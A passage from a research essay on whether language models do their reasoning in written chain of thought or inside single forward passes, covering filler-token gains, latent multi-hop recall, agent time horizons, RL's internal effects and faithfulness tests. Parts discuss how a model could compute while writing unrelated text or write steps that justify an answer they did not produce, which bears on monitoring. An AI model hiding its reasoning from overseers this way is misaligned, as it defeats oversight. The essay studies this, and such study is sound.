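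The gains also level off. On the arithmetic set, Opus 4.5 solved 46.2% with the problem stated once, 55.1% with two copies, and 59.9% with either five or forty. This is consistent with the network running out of useful parallel work, but doesn't prove it. No one has yet shown what the models compute at these positions. Greenblatt first called the effect a very basic form of metacognition, because the network has to assign different work to identical-looking tokens, but later conceded that another word would have been better.

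Anthropic reached the same view of the mechanism in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It believes the model gets a limited benefit from filler and that the extra computation must be almost strictly parallel. This matters for oversight because a model could do the same kind of computation while writing unrelated text in its chain of thought. But it could not carry out a long hidden sequence of steps this way unless the words somehow encoded the results.

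### Chaining recalled facts

The steps a model takes on a math problem are hard to count, because mathematics mixes knowledge, arithmetic and insight. They are easier to count in questions that chain known facts. One such question asks for the motto of the state that was Xth to join the US, where X is the atomic number of selenium. Answering it takes three steps: from selenium to 34, from 34 to Kansas, and from Kansas to "Ad astra per aspera".

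For a long time, models were poor at combining facts without writing, and their successes were hard to interpret because a model may have seen the first and last items together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one of the two was a real fact. Testing with invented facts rules out the shortcut, but it may understate what a model can do with facts it learned in pretraining.

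Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) returned to natural facts, using pairs unlikely to occur together and questions where always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step ones. With filler, Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34% with filler, and 46% and 18% without it. No model did clearly better than chance on four-step questions.

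The Gemini results need some caution because users can't switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the start of the model's reply, and he counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He thinks it a little less than 10% likely that hidden reasoning inflated the scores significantly. The near-chance results on four steps are evidence against this, since a model using hidden reasoning to write out its steps should have done well on those too.

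Another of his tests measures how much accuracy falls when a question requires one more dependent step. The easier questions ask for the sum of two recalled numbers, and the harder ones ask for the chemical element whose atomic number is that sum. Both sets draw on nearly the same facts, and the harder questions add only a lookup that models find easy by itself. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped from 89% to 36%, and Opus 4.5's from 86% to 7%.

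Models can recall more facts side by side more easily than they can chain them, as the theory would suggest, but Greenblatt had expected a bigger difference. When Gemini 3 Pro added six recalled numbers, its answer was within 10 of the correct total three quarters of the time, with a typical total close to 300. This looks more like good approximation than exact addition.

Opus 4.5 did much better when Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt, as a table for each step. With the tables and the problem repeated, it made no mistakes on two-step or three-step questions and got more than 75% of the four-step questions right. The questions still required the same number of dependent lookups, so a shortage of layers can't fully explain its failures with recalled facts. Attention can look up a table in the prompt at many layers, so the result fits the suspicion behind *Hopping Too Late* that models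 find the first fact too late to recall the second.

This also makes fact chaining a questionable measure of general reasoning. Opus 4 did better at it than the newer Opus 4.5, despite being worse at mathematics. One commenter suggested that Opus 4.5, at a third of the price, may be a smaller model. When Greenblatt restricted the two-step questions to better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, so these scores depend on how reliably a model recalls the facts as well as on how many steps it can take.

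Less evidence is available for models released later in 2026. Anthropic states that Mythos Preview's time horizon in mathematics is much longer with a chain of thought than without one, but it redacted the supporting detail. Writing out reasoning therefore still gave an advantage in April 2026.

### Agents that may write

METR's own horizons are for agents, models that work on a task over many steps, reasoning in text and using tools. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, reports that these horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or roughly a sevenfold increase per year. The no-CoT horizon doubled every nine months, or about a 2.5-fold increase per year. If both trends held for two years, the agent horizon would grow by a factor of 48 and the no-CoT horizon by a factor of 6.

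How fast the agents' time horizons grow depends on the period measured. METR finds that they have doubled every 196 days since 2019, or every 89 days if it counts only models since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links the faster recent growth to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will slow once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. More recent comparisons are difficult because the tasks have become too easy for the agents. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

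In January, METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, about 90 times its no-CoT horizon in mathematics. The ratio means very little. METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, so some of its gain over a single pass comes from using a computer. The human times behind the two horizons may not be comparable either. METR paid professionals to attempt most of its tasks, although it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or longer.

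Growth rates are somewhat safer to compare, because a constant error in the human times cancels out. But the rates still come from different kinds of task, and they may also be affected by how unnatural it is for a reasoning model to answer immediately. The prompt format alone can make a large difference. On sums of two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 65% with no worked examples and the problem stated once, and 85% with the problem repeated five times. If newer models have less practice at answering immediately, their no-CoT scores may increasingly understate what a single pass can do, which would make the trend look slower than it is.

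Even a real gap in growth rates wouldn't show that single passes contributed little to the agents' progress, because a small improvement in each step can make much longer tasks possible. Suppose an agent fails if any one step goes wrong. If each step is 99% reliable, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, that doubles to 138, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point. This model is too simple, because real agents can notice and fix mistakes, but it shows how modest gains within each pass could produce rapid gains for agents that write.

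The gap does support the narrower conclusion that growth in models' ability to solve longer problems in one pass can't by itself explain the improvement in agents, which has been much faster. For example, the horizon of OpenAI's models on METR's newer tasks rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 214 minutes for GPT-5. On Greenblatt's mathematics problems, GPT-4o solved 19.2% without writing, and GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5, solved 20.9%.

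### Single-pass ability has kept growing

Anthropic's models improved on both measures. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 solved 23%, 37% and 45% of the mathematics problems without written reasoning, and their agent horizons rose from 60 to 101 to 320 minutes. All three can also reason at length in writing. The replacement hypothesis holds that learning to do this generally displaces a model's internal computation. If so, we would expect no-CoT scores to fall from one generation to the next. In mathematics they rose, except that OpenAI's stayed level until GPT-5.2, which clearly improved.

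That is evidence against large-scale replacement, but it can't rule out a smaller loss. Successive models differ in size and pretraining data as well as in how much reinforcement learning they received, so better pretraining might have added more single-pass ability than the later training removed. Separating the two effects requires measuring the same model before and after it is trained to reason.

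Extension is the most natural explanation for the problems that Opus 4.5 solves only when it writes. No earlier Claude model in Greenblatt's test had a higher no-CoT score, so there is no sign that writing replaced an older ability. The problems that Opus 4.5 can solve with or without writing are harder to classify. It may write out steps it doesn't need, which would fit relocation, or it may do much of the computation internally even while it writes.

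*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) argues that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. When models had to answer before writing any reasoning, their accuracy on school mathematics was around 20% in widely used languages such as French and Chinese. They showed almost no ability to solve AIME problems this way. The models also often reached the right answer partway through their reasoning, before it appeared in the text. But without written reasoning, they failed around 80% of even the easier problems in these languages, and a model stopped partway could already use everything it had written so far.

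As single passes get stronger, some work may be moving from the text back into the network. *Capable yet Parsimonious* found that GPT-6 Astra skips elementary steps and writes only the crucial ones, which suggests that it does the rest internally. In the table puzzle, this would be like writing 6, 4 and 7 instead of all six digits. Such a model could write less per problem and still depend on its text for the problems that need the longest chains.

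## What does reinforcement learning change inside the model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes a network's weights but not its architecture. It can therefore change what each forward pass computes and which tokens the model tends to write, but it can't make the pass deeper.

Most of the evidence suggests that RL changes what models write. Researchers have found little sign that it builds new mechanisms for solving problems within a single forward pass, but they have rarely compared how well the same model answers without written reasoning before and after RL.

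### How rewarding correct answers lengthens reasoning

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains the lengthening with a toy task. A model reads a list of +1s and −1s and has to give their product. This is the parity problem again, since the product is −1 when the number of −1s is odd. Short training examples give the answer immediately, while long ones show the running product after each number. For the list −1, +1, −1, −1, a long example continues with −1, −1, +1, −1.

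Even a shallow transformer can compute parity in one pass, but learning to do so from final answers alone takes an impractical number of examples when the list is long. Learning the written method is easy, because each step only multiplies two numbers. After pretraining, the models therefore wrote a correct long solution about as often as long solutions appeared in the data. Otherwise, they wrote a short answer that was correct about half the time.

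Suppose 10% of the examples are long. Out of 1,000 attempts, the model writes 100 long solutions, all correct, and 900 short answers, of which 450 are correct. The simplest RL algorithm in the study discards the wrong attempts and trains the model to imitate the rest. Long solutions make up 100 of the remaining 550, so the model now writes them 18% of the time. That share rises to 31% after a second round and 47% after a third. Each round turns a share p into 2p / (1 + p), which doubles the odds of a long solution.

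Accuracy can jump even though this share, p, rises smoothly. Researchers often test models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Every long solution starts by copying the first number, and so do half of the short answers, by chance. After writing that number, the model will continue if long solutions are more common than these short answers (p > (1 − p)/2). When p passes one third, the greedy model therefore switches from stopping after one token, which is right half the time, to writing out every step, which is always right. Even if only 1% of the examples are long, six rounds are enough to cross this threshold.

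Long attempts become more common because they succeed more often, even though the reward doesn't depend on length. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model and a reward for getting the whole written solution right. In their experiments with transformers, rewarding only the final answer usually worked too. When the lists had 50 numbers and 25% of the examples were long, responses grew from 1 token to 50 while greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100%.

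RL could only amplify a method that the model had already learned in pretraining. When RL started too early, responses could get longer without becoming reliably correct. In the hardest multiplication task, which used seven-digit numbers and in which 10% of the examples were long, the model never learned the written method in pretraining, and RL failed.

The match with real reasoning models is only partial. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B on school maths problems, only 5% of which came with written reasoning. With RL, it quickly became as accurate as a model trained on full reasoning for every problem. It then surpassed that model, while its solutions kept getting longer and stopped resembling the training examples. The researchers suspect that at this stage the model was drawing on its pretraining data.

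The parity task is a case of extension, because the written steps perform computation that the trained network never learned to do in a single pass. It also shows that extension can occur when a problem is too hard to learn to solve in one pass, even if one pass is deep enough to solve it.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Real base models may also contain most of what they need to reason at length. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by steering base models at the right moments to see whether they would reason like the reasoning models trained from them.

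The researchers began by sorting a reasoning model's sentences into categories. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small network that describes each vector as a combination of a few learned features. Sparse autoencoders usually have thousands of features, but the final versions here had only 5 to 15, so each feature had to represent a broad type of sentence. A language model then named the features from example sentences. Categories of this kind include checking an intermediate result, backtracking and setting a subgoal. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points, an average of 93% of the features matched between runs.

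Next, they trained a steering vector for each category, which is a direction added to a model's activations to produce a behaviour. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and marked every position where the two models predicted different next tokens. The autoencoder assigned each marked position a category, and they trained that category's vector to push the base model toward the reasoning model's token. They also trained a small network to set the strength of the push, and kept the base model's weights fixed.

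At each step of a new problem, both models process the text so far and predict the next token. If the predictions match, the hybrid system writes that token. If the predictions differ, the system uses the reasoning model's activations to select a category, then adds the corresponding vector to the base model's activations about 37% of the way through the network. The base model then produces the token.

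The main measure is how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closes. On MATH-500, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% and its RL-trained version, ORZ-32B, scored 95.8%. The hybrid scored 81.8%, which closes 60% of the gap. The table gives this percentage for all nine pairs.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
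| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

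The average is 76% for the RL-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, which matches these figures only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The difference in recovery between RL-trained and distilled models is large, and it holds when the base model is the same size. But the 76% average includes weaker results for larger models on harder problems. On the two MATH sets, the hybrid recovers only about half of what RL added to the 7B and 32B models. The very high figures for the smallest model are percentages of gains of less than ten points. All four RL-trained models come from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero. The researchers also acknowledge that low recovery for distilled models could mean that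 their method failed to find the right vectors.

My main concern is that the switch gives the hybrid a lot of help. At every token, the reasoning model reads the whole problem and everything written so far. Suppose the base model is about to write 5 instead of 8 in the table puzzle, and the reasoning model predicts 8. Comparing their predictions exposes the mistake just before it happens. If 8 was the base model's second choice, the vector may only need to push it away from 5, without containing any information about the 8. Some of the recovered accuracy could therefore come from computation in the reasoning model's own forward passes.

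Venhoff and colleagues respond to a related worry by arguing that a handful of vectors, applied to 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL-trained pairs, can't carry enough information to produce correct answers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a choice among 15 categories can convey almost 4 bits. At that rate, 50 steered tokens could carry nearly 200 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10. A hidden code is unlikely, since nothing trained the vectors to transmit answers, but steering could flag errors without one.

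Their control experiments are more reassuring. With the full method, the 1.5B and 32B RL pairs recover about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the category at random lowers this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions makes the hybrid worse than the base model, so steering in an arbitrary direction at the right moment is not enough. Steering at random positions recovers nothing in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one, so the timing matters too. A useful further control would take the base model's second choice at every disagreement, to measure how much the flagging alone contributes.

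### Small changes with large effects

Other studies also find that training builds on what the base model already represents. Ward, Lin and colleagues (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, 2025) studied backtracking, where a model writes something like "Wait" and tries a different approach. They ran text from a distilled reasoning model through its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and collected the base model's activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted the average activation from these to get a direction.

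Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack far more often. Neither this direction nor a similar one taken from the reasoning model had that effect when added to the base model. So the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and the network learned during training to respond to it. This is only part of the mechanism, because the direction is often active when no backtracking follows.

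The result complicates the contrast between RL and distillation, since this model is distilled. But the two findings are compatible, because distillation could teach a new response to a signal the base model already has, in which case steering the base model would not reproduce the behaviour.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on where the gains arise. They froze all of a model's weights and used RL to train a single steering vector at one layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full RL training. Because no attention or feedforward computation comes after this vector, it leaves the layers' computations on any given text unchanged and affects only which token comes next. That much of the gain was therefore available without improving the computation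 inside a pass.

The last-layer vector mostly raised the probability of starting the response with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt improved the untrained model by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Presumably this opening leads into a worked solution that the model could already write. A vector one layer lower did better still, partly by favouring words such as "calculations" over "solution". The last-layer effect was much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so its size may be specific to the Qwen model.

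Changes to the weights also look simple. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the original weights from the RL-trained ones and kept only the largest component of the change in each weight matrix. This component is a rank-1 matrix. It adds one fixed direction to the output, much like a steering vector, but scales that direction by how strongly one pattern is present in the incoming vector.

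After rescaling, these components gave about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on average. This is a weaker result than recovering 99% of the gain from training, because the base model's accuracy counts toward the total. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, for example, the base model already has 75% of the final accuracy. Still, the same reduction worked poorly for distillation and supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions), where the changes to the weights were 10 to 100 times larger. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning strongly shifted activations and output probabilities, while RL shifted them much less.

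A large model has hundreds of weight matrices, so even a rank-1 change to each could together have quite complicated effects. The rank-1 result makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning rebuilds the whole network, but it doesn't show whether the changes affect the written reasoning or the computation within each forward pass.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) argue in *Thinking Sparks!* that training creates new components. They identified the attention heads that matter in a trained model but not in its baseline. Fine-tuning on reasoning text produced many such heads, most of which stayed important until training ended. GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each attempt against others at the same problem, produced only a few, and many of those lost their importance as the reward fluctuated.

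It is doubtful that these are reasoning heads. Park and colleagues found them by contrasting typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model. This method could pick out heads that control style. Disabling the heads didn't settle the matter either. It lowered a 1.5B distilled model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30, but raised the 7B model's score from 40% to 53.3%.

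### What probes find before and during the writing

If RL improved the computation within a forward pass, we might expect the model's activations to contain more useful information after training. Researchers test for this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from the activations.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), Nagar and Tan used RL to train three small models to play tic-tac-toe. The trained models chose the best move 27% to 76% of the time, while the untrained models did so at most 8% of the time, even when forced to use the right format. But probes found no new information about the board after training. Before training, probes could already identify with perfect accuracy whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They could only partly identify strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, and training didn't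 improve this.

Training did change how prominent the information was. In the middle layers of the best model, game progression came to dominate the arrangement of the activations, and whose turn it was became much less prominent. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to rely more on cues in the prompt, without developing strategic concepts. But they took these readings at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the readings would miss a threat that the model worked out in its text. The probes do suggest that RL didn't teach these networks to work out the strategic situation before they start writing.

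Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into a 1B model's solutions and trained probes to detect them from the model's activations during the reasoning. The probes worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints of RL training. A probe trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones succeeded at the answer token but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. However, the model improved only from 58.0% to 61.3% over this period, and the earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps of RL, so the study would have missed a change in those first steps.

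In a study of addition, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) measured how well models write reasoning separately from how well they use it. Dalton compared three successive versions of the 7B model Olmo-3. The first was trained on example answers, the second was further trained on preferences between answers, and the third was trained with RL after both of those stages. Each version wrote out solutions, then gave final answers from its own solutions and from those of the other two.

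All three versions were more accurate when they read text from the RL-trained version, and they did about equally well when they read the same text. RL therefore helped by making the written text more useful, and the earlier versions could already use that text. Probes for the carried digits were also about as accurate before RL as after. However, Dalton could not reliably change the model's carries by altering its activations, so the probes may have detected information that the model doesn't use.

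### Reasoning outside the thinking block

Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write their reasoning in a marked block before answering, and a non-thinking mode, in which the software inserts an empty block. Developers sometimes apply RL in the non-thinking mode and report better accuracy. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reasoning can move into the answer, so better accuracy in this mode doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs less written reasoning.

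They trained three Qwen3 models this way. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, while its responses grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as common. In thinking mode, the original model scored 74% and wrote at least 16,000 tokens per problem. Even before RL, the model wrote thousands of tokens after its empty thinking block, so non-thinking accuracy is very different from no-CoT accuracy.

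Pushing the weights further in the direction RL had moved them made the model behave more as it does in thinking mode. When Zhu and colleagues multiplied the RL-induced change by three, 51% of responses contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although no block was open. The marker usually appeared about nine tenths of the way through the response, as it does in thinking mode. Scaling the change raised accuracy to as much as 72%, but never above the original model's thinking-mode score.

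To test whether this shift caused the gain, they identified the eight directions per layer that best separate the two modes in the original model. While the RL-trained model was writing, they reset its activations along these directions to the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 41% to 24%, which removed three quarters of the gain. Giving the original model the RL-trained model's values along the same directions produced half of the gain. Resetting the eight directions along which activations vary most removed only 22% of the gain, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing just any important part of the activations.

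A few attention heads do much to keep the model in non-thinking mode by attending to the empty block. In the 8B model, the researchers cut off access to the block for the 5% of heads that attend to it most, and the model's activations moved 78% of the way toward thinking mode. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads moved the activations 3%. Replacing the output of one of the high-attention heads with the RL-trained model's version produced 44% of the shift caused by training. These head experiments measured activations on fixed text, so they don't show how much accuracy depends on each head.

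The cause resembles the one in the parity task. Among attempts at the same problem, correct ones looked slightly more like thinking-mode text than wrong ones did. A single training step on these rewards moved the model toward thinking mode, and shuffling the rewards within each group removed the effect. RL made a style of writing the model could already produce more common in a mode meant to work without it.

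### Does RL add ability or sharpen it?

This bears on a dispute about whether RL lets models solve problems that their base models can't. The dispute began with a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, which compared models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. According to Bangera and Gupta's summary, RL improved accuracy on the first attempt but narrowed the set of problems that a model could solve in up to 256 attempts. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the pattern held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and that base models already used strategies previously credited to RL.

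On this view, RL only sharpens the model, making good solutions more likely without adding new ones. Bangera and Gupta also cite work by Karan and Du, who matched the performance of RL-trained models without any training, by resampling a base model's text in favour of sequences to which it assigns high probability. The base model could also already solve all 29 of the school-level problems mentioned earlier, which fits this view.

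This evidence is difficult to interpret at high values of k, though. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 92% chance of getting at least one of 256 attempts right, even if it is only guessing blindly among 100 possible answers. Some researchers therefore count an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and by this stricter measure they find that RL does extend what models can solve in mathematics.

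The narrowing isn't universal either. In Bangera and Gupta's small model, pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during RL, a gain of only three problems out of 128. They take this as proof that the knowledge was already there, but without a measurement from before RL, the result can't show what the original model knew.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) argues that RL can use only the resources a model already has, whereas distillation can add new knowledge from a teacher. When the researchers distilled reasoning patterns without new knowledge, the student model improved on easier questions and got worse on the hardest ones, much as models do under RL.

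The parity and multiplication experiments suggest that the two sides disagree partly about what counts as an ability. Before RL, a model multiplying five-digit numbers wrote a correct solution in about a quarter of its sampled attempts, but its greedy answers were almost always wrong. After RL, its greedy answers were almost always right, though the solutions contained nothing new. Whether RL gave the model a new ability therefore depends on whether an ability has to be reliable.

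The dispute over whether reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities or extends them matters less than it seems to for the question of where computation happens. Both sides count answers that come after written reasoning, so training can sharpen and extend the abilities of the same model.

### No-CoT accuracy before and after training

Researchers could settle the choice between extension, relocation and replacement with a simple test: make a base model answer a fixed set of problems immediately, before and after training it with RL to reason at length. I'd expect someone to have done this for mathematics, but a clean version seems to be missing from the literature, or at least hard to find.

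He and colleagues forced four reasoning models to answer MATH-500 problems immediately, but a before-and-after comparison would also need the same test on the base models. Dalton's study of addition includes immediate answers at each stage, but it starts from a model already trained on example answers. Its main comparison also drops problems where a response never finished, so the versions are compared on different sets of problems. Within these sets, only the RL-trained version gained significantly from written reasoning, by 6.2 points, and its gain was not significantly larger than that of the version trained on examples.

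In the closest matching study, *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason before choosing actions in tasks such as simulated housework. At each checkpoint, they also made the model name its next action immediately, without reasoning. Training raised accuracy in parallel with and without written reasoning, so the gap between the two stayed about the same, including on unseen tasks.

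This is the opposite of what replacement predicts, but it may not carry over to RL on mathematics. The main accuracy curves come from supervised training, which teaches the model the correct action directly. The prompts are also long and often make the next action fairly obvious, so choosing well may take few dependent steps. For RL, Liu and colleagues report a similar trend in a different test, in which they replaced the model's reasoning with text that supported another action. Later checkpoints were more likely to still choose the action they would have chosen without any reasoning.

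*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on LessWrong, offers a possible explanation: the model can learn to earn the reward through either written or unwritten reasoning, and it relies on whichever it learns first. If a task is easy to learn in a single pass, the network may come to solve it that way and keep writing reasoning it no longer needs. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports a result consistent with this. On tasks where the written reasoning mattered little, training without any reasoning brought similar gains. On problems with long chains of dependent steps, the model should usually learn to rely on written reasoning, as it does in the parity task.

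A fair test would also have to account for reasoning models having little practice at answering immediately. Giving the base model and the RL-trained model the same brief training in immediate answering would help show whether the RL-trained model has lost an ability or is only unfamiliar with the format.

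## Do the written steps do the work, or report work done elsewhere?

Even without a clean comparison of the same model before and after training, researchers can test a finished model by altering or removing its written reasoning. The results seem contradictory at first, because these changes sometimes have little effect on the answer and sometimes make the model fail completely. Some of the confusion comes from conflating whether the answer causally depends on the text with whether the text, read as ordinary English, describes the computation that produced the answer.

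A model's written steps can justify an answer they didn't produce. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who remembers that 4 + 7 is 11 but writes out the steps when asked to show their work. A model could do the same with the table puzzle if it found the final 7 in one pass and then wrote 8, 6, 1, 4, 0, 7 anyway. A model can also depend on text that misleads its reader. If it added ten to every digit it wrote, as in the earlier example, it would need those numbers to reach its answer, but a reader who took them literally would misunderstand them.

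### Text that carries a result without explaining it

Levy and colleagues call their account State over Tokens. In computing, a state is whatever a process has to keep to continue, and it need not record how the process got there. Their example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that reads the list so far and appends the next number needs the earlier numbers to produce 42. But the list doesn't contain the multiplications or additions, and a different procedure could have produced the same list.

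They conclude that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, and that researchers should decode it as state instead of reading it as English. The example shows that text can carry a computation without explaining it, but not how often this happens in real models. The evidence they cite shows that reasoning text sometimes omits or misstates what mattered, not that it always does.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning carries hidden information in its exact wording. A second language model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the reworded text. Its accuracy stayed about the same, so most of what it used from the text seems to have been the ordinary meaning. However, that model wrote only about four sentences per question and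 predates today's reasoning models.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham and colleagues introduced several other tests that researchers still use. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to their main model, an assistant with 175 billion parameters. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence, asked for an answer, and checked whether it matched the answer after the full reasoning. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The table shows how often the answer changed on five of the sets, averaged over the positions of the cut or the mistake.

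| Task | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | 23% | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 0.8 |

On easy science questions, the model would nearly always have given the same answer before writing anything, but on algebra it often wouldn't have. The LogiQA results are harder to interpret, because the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. The model was right only 42% of the time without reasoning, so many of its answers were probably guesses that any extra text could change. A changed answer is therefore not enough to show that the text did useful computation.

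He and colleagues ran the cutting test on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, with problems from the 2024 AIME. When they kept the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning, the model got 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems right. The answer already appeared somewhere in the kept text for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems. Accuracy was below that share at every cut, so there is no sign that the model had worked out many answers internally long before writing them down.

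They also put the sentences of finished reasoning in random order, which changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or benchmark. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting all of the reasoning. Finished reasoning usually contains a sentence that states the answer, so the model only has to find it. The order of the steps may still have been essential while the model was writing them.

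### Corrupting a step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted steps on a larger scale. For questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, they altered one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operation. On the other benchmarks they inserted misleading text, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

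| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, a corrupted step does more damage on benchmarks where the model is weaker. Jia and Mu conclude that the answer comes to depend on the written reasoning as tasks get harder for the model. They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the kind of corruption. That seems to understate how much the kind of corruption matters, since on BBH's multi-step arithmetic, a changed number led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for misleading text.

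It is also unclear whether the test measures computation. Within MMLU, Gemma's rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, a subject that mostly requires recall and few dependent steps. When a model can't recall the answer, it may base its answer on a confident statement in its reasoning.

Recoveries are also ambiguous, because a model that reaches the right answer despite a corrupted step may have either ignored the step or read and corrected it, as when it writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". When Gemma recovered, an automatic judge labelled between 4% and 89% of cases as silently ignoring the error, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions, and nearly all the others as explicit corrections. In a random sample from BBH, human raters attributed 24% of outcomes to the corrupted step, compared with 44% under the automatic labels.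 The human raters' figures were 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, which kept the benchmarks in the same order.

The distilled reasoning model resists corruption much better, which Jia and Mu attribute to a habit of checking its work. But they corrupted steps that it wrote after its thinking block. By then it had probably worked out the answer, so its resistance is weak evidence of how much it needs the thinking block.

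### Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text

Researchers have also used filler tokens to replace reasoning that a model has already written. When Lanham and colleagues replaced reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy was no better than with an immediate answer, as with the older models in Greenblatt's experiments. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B's reasoning with filler, its accuracy fell by 82 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME.

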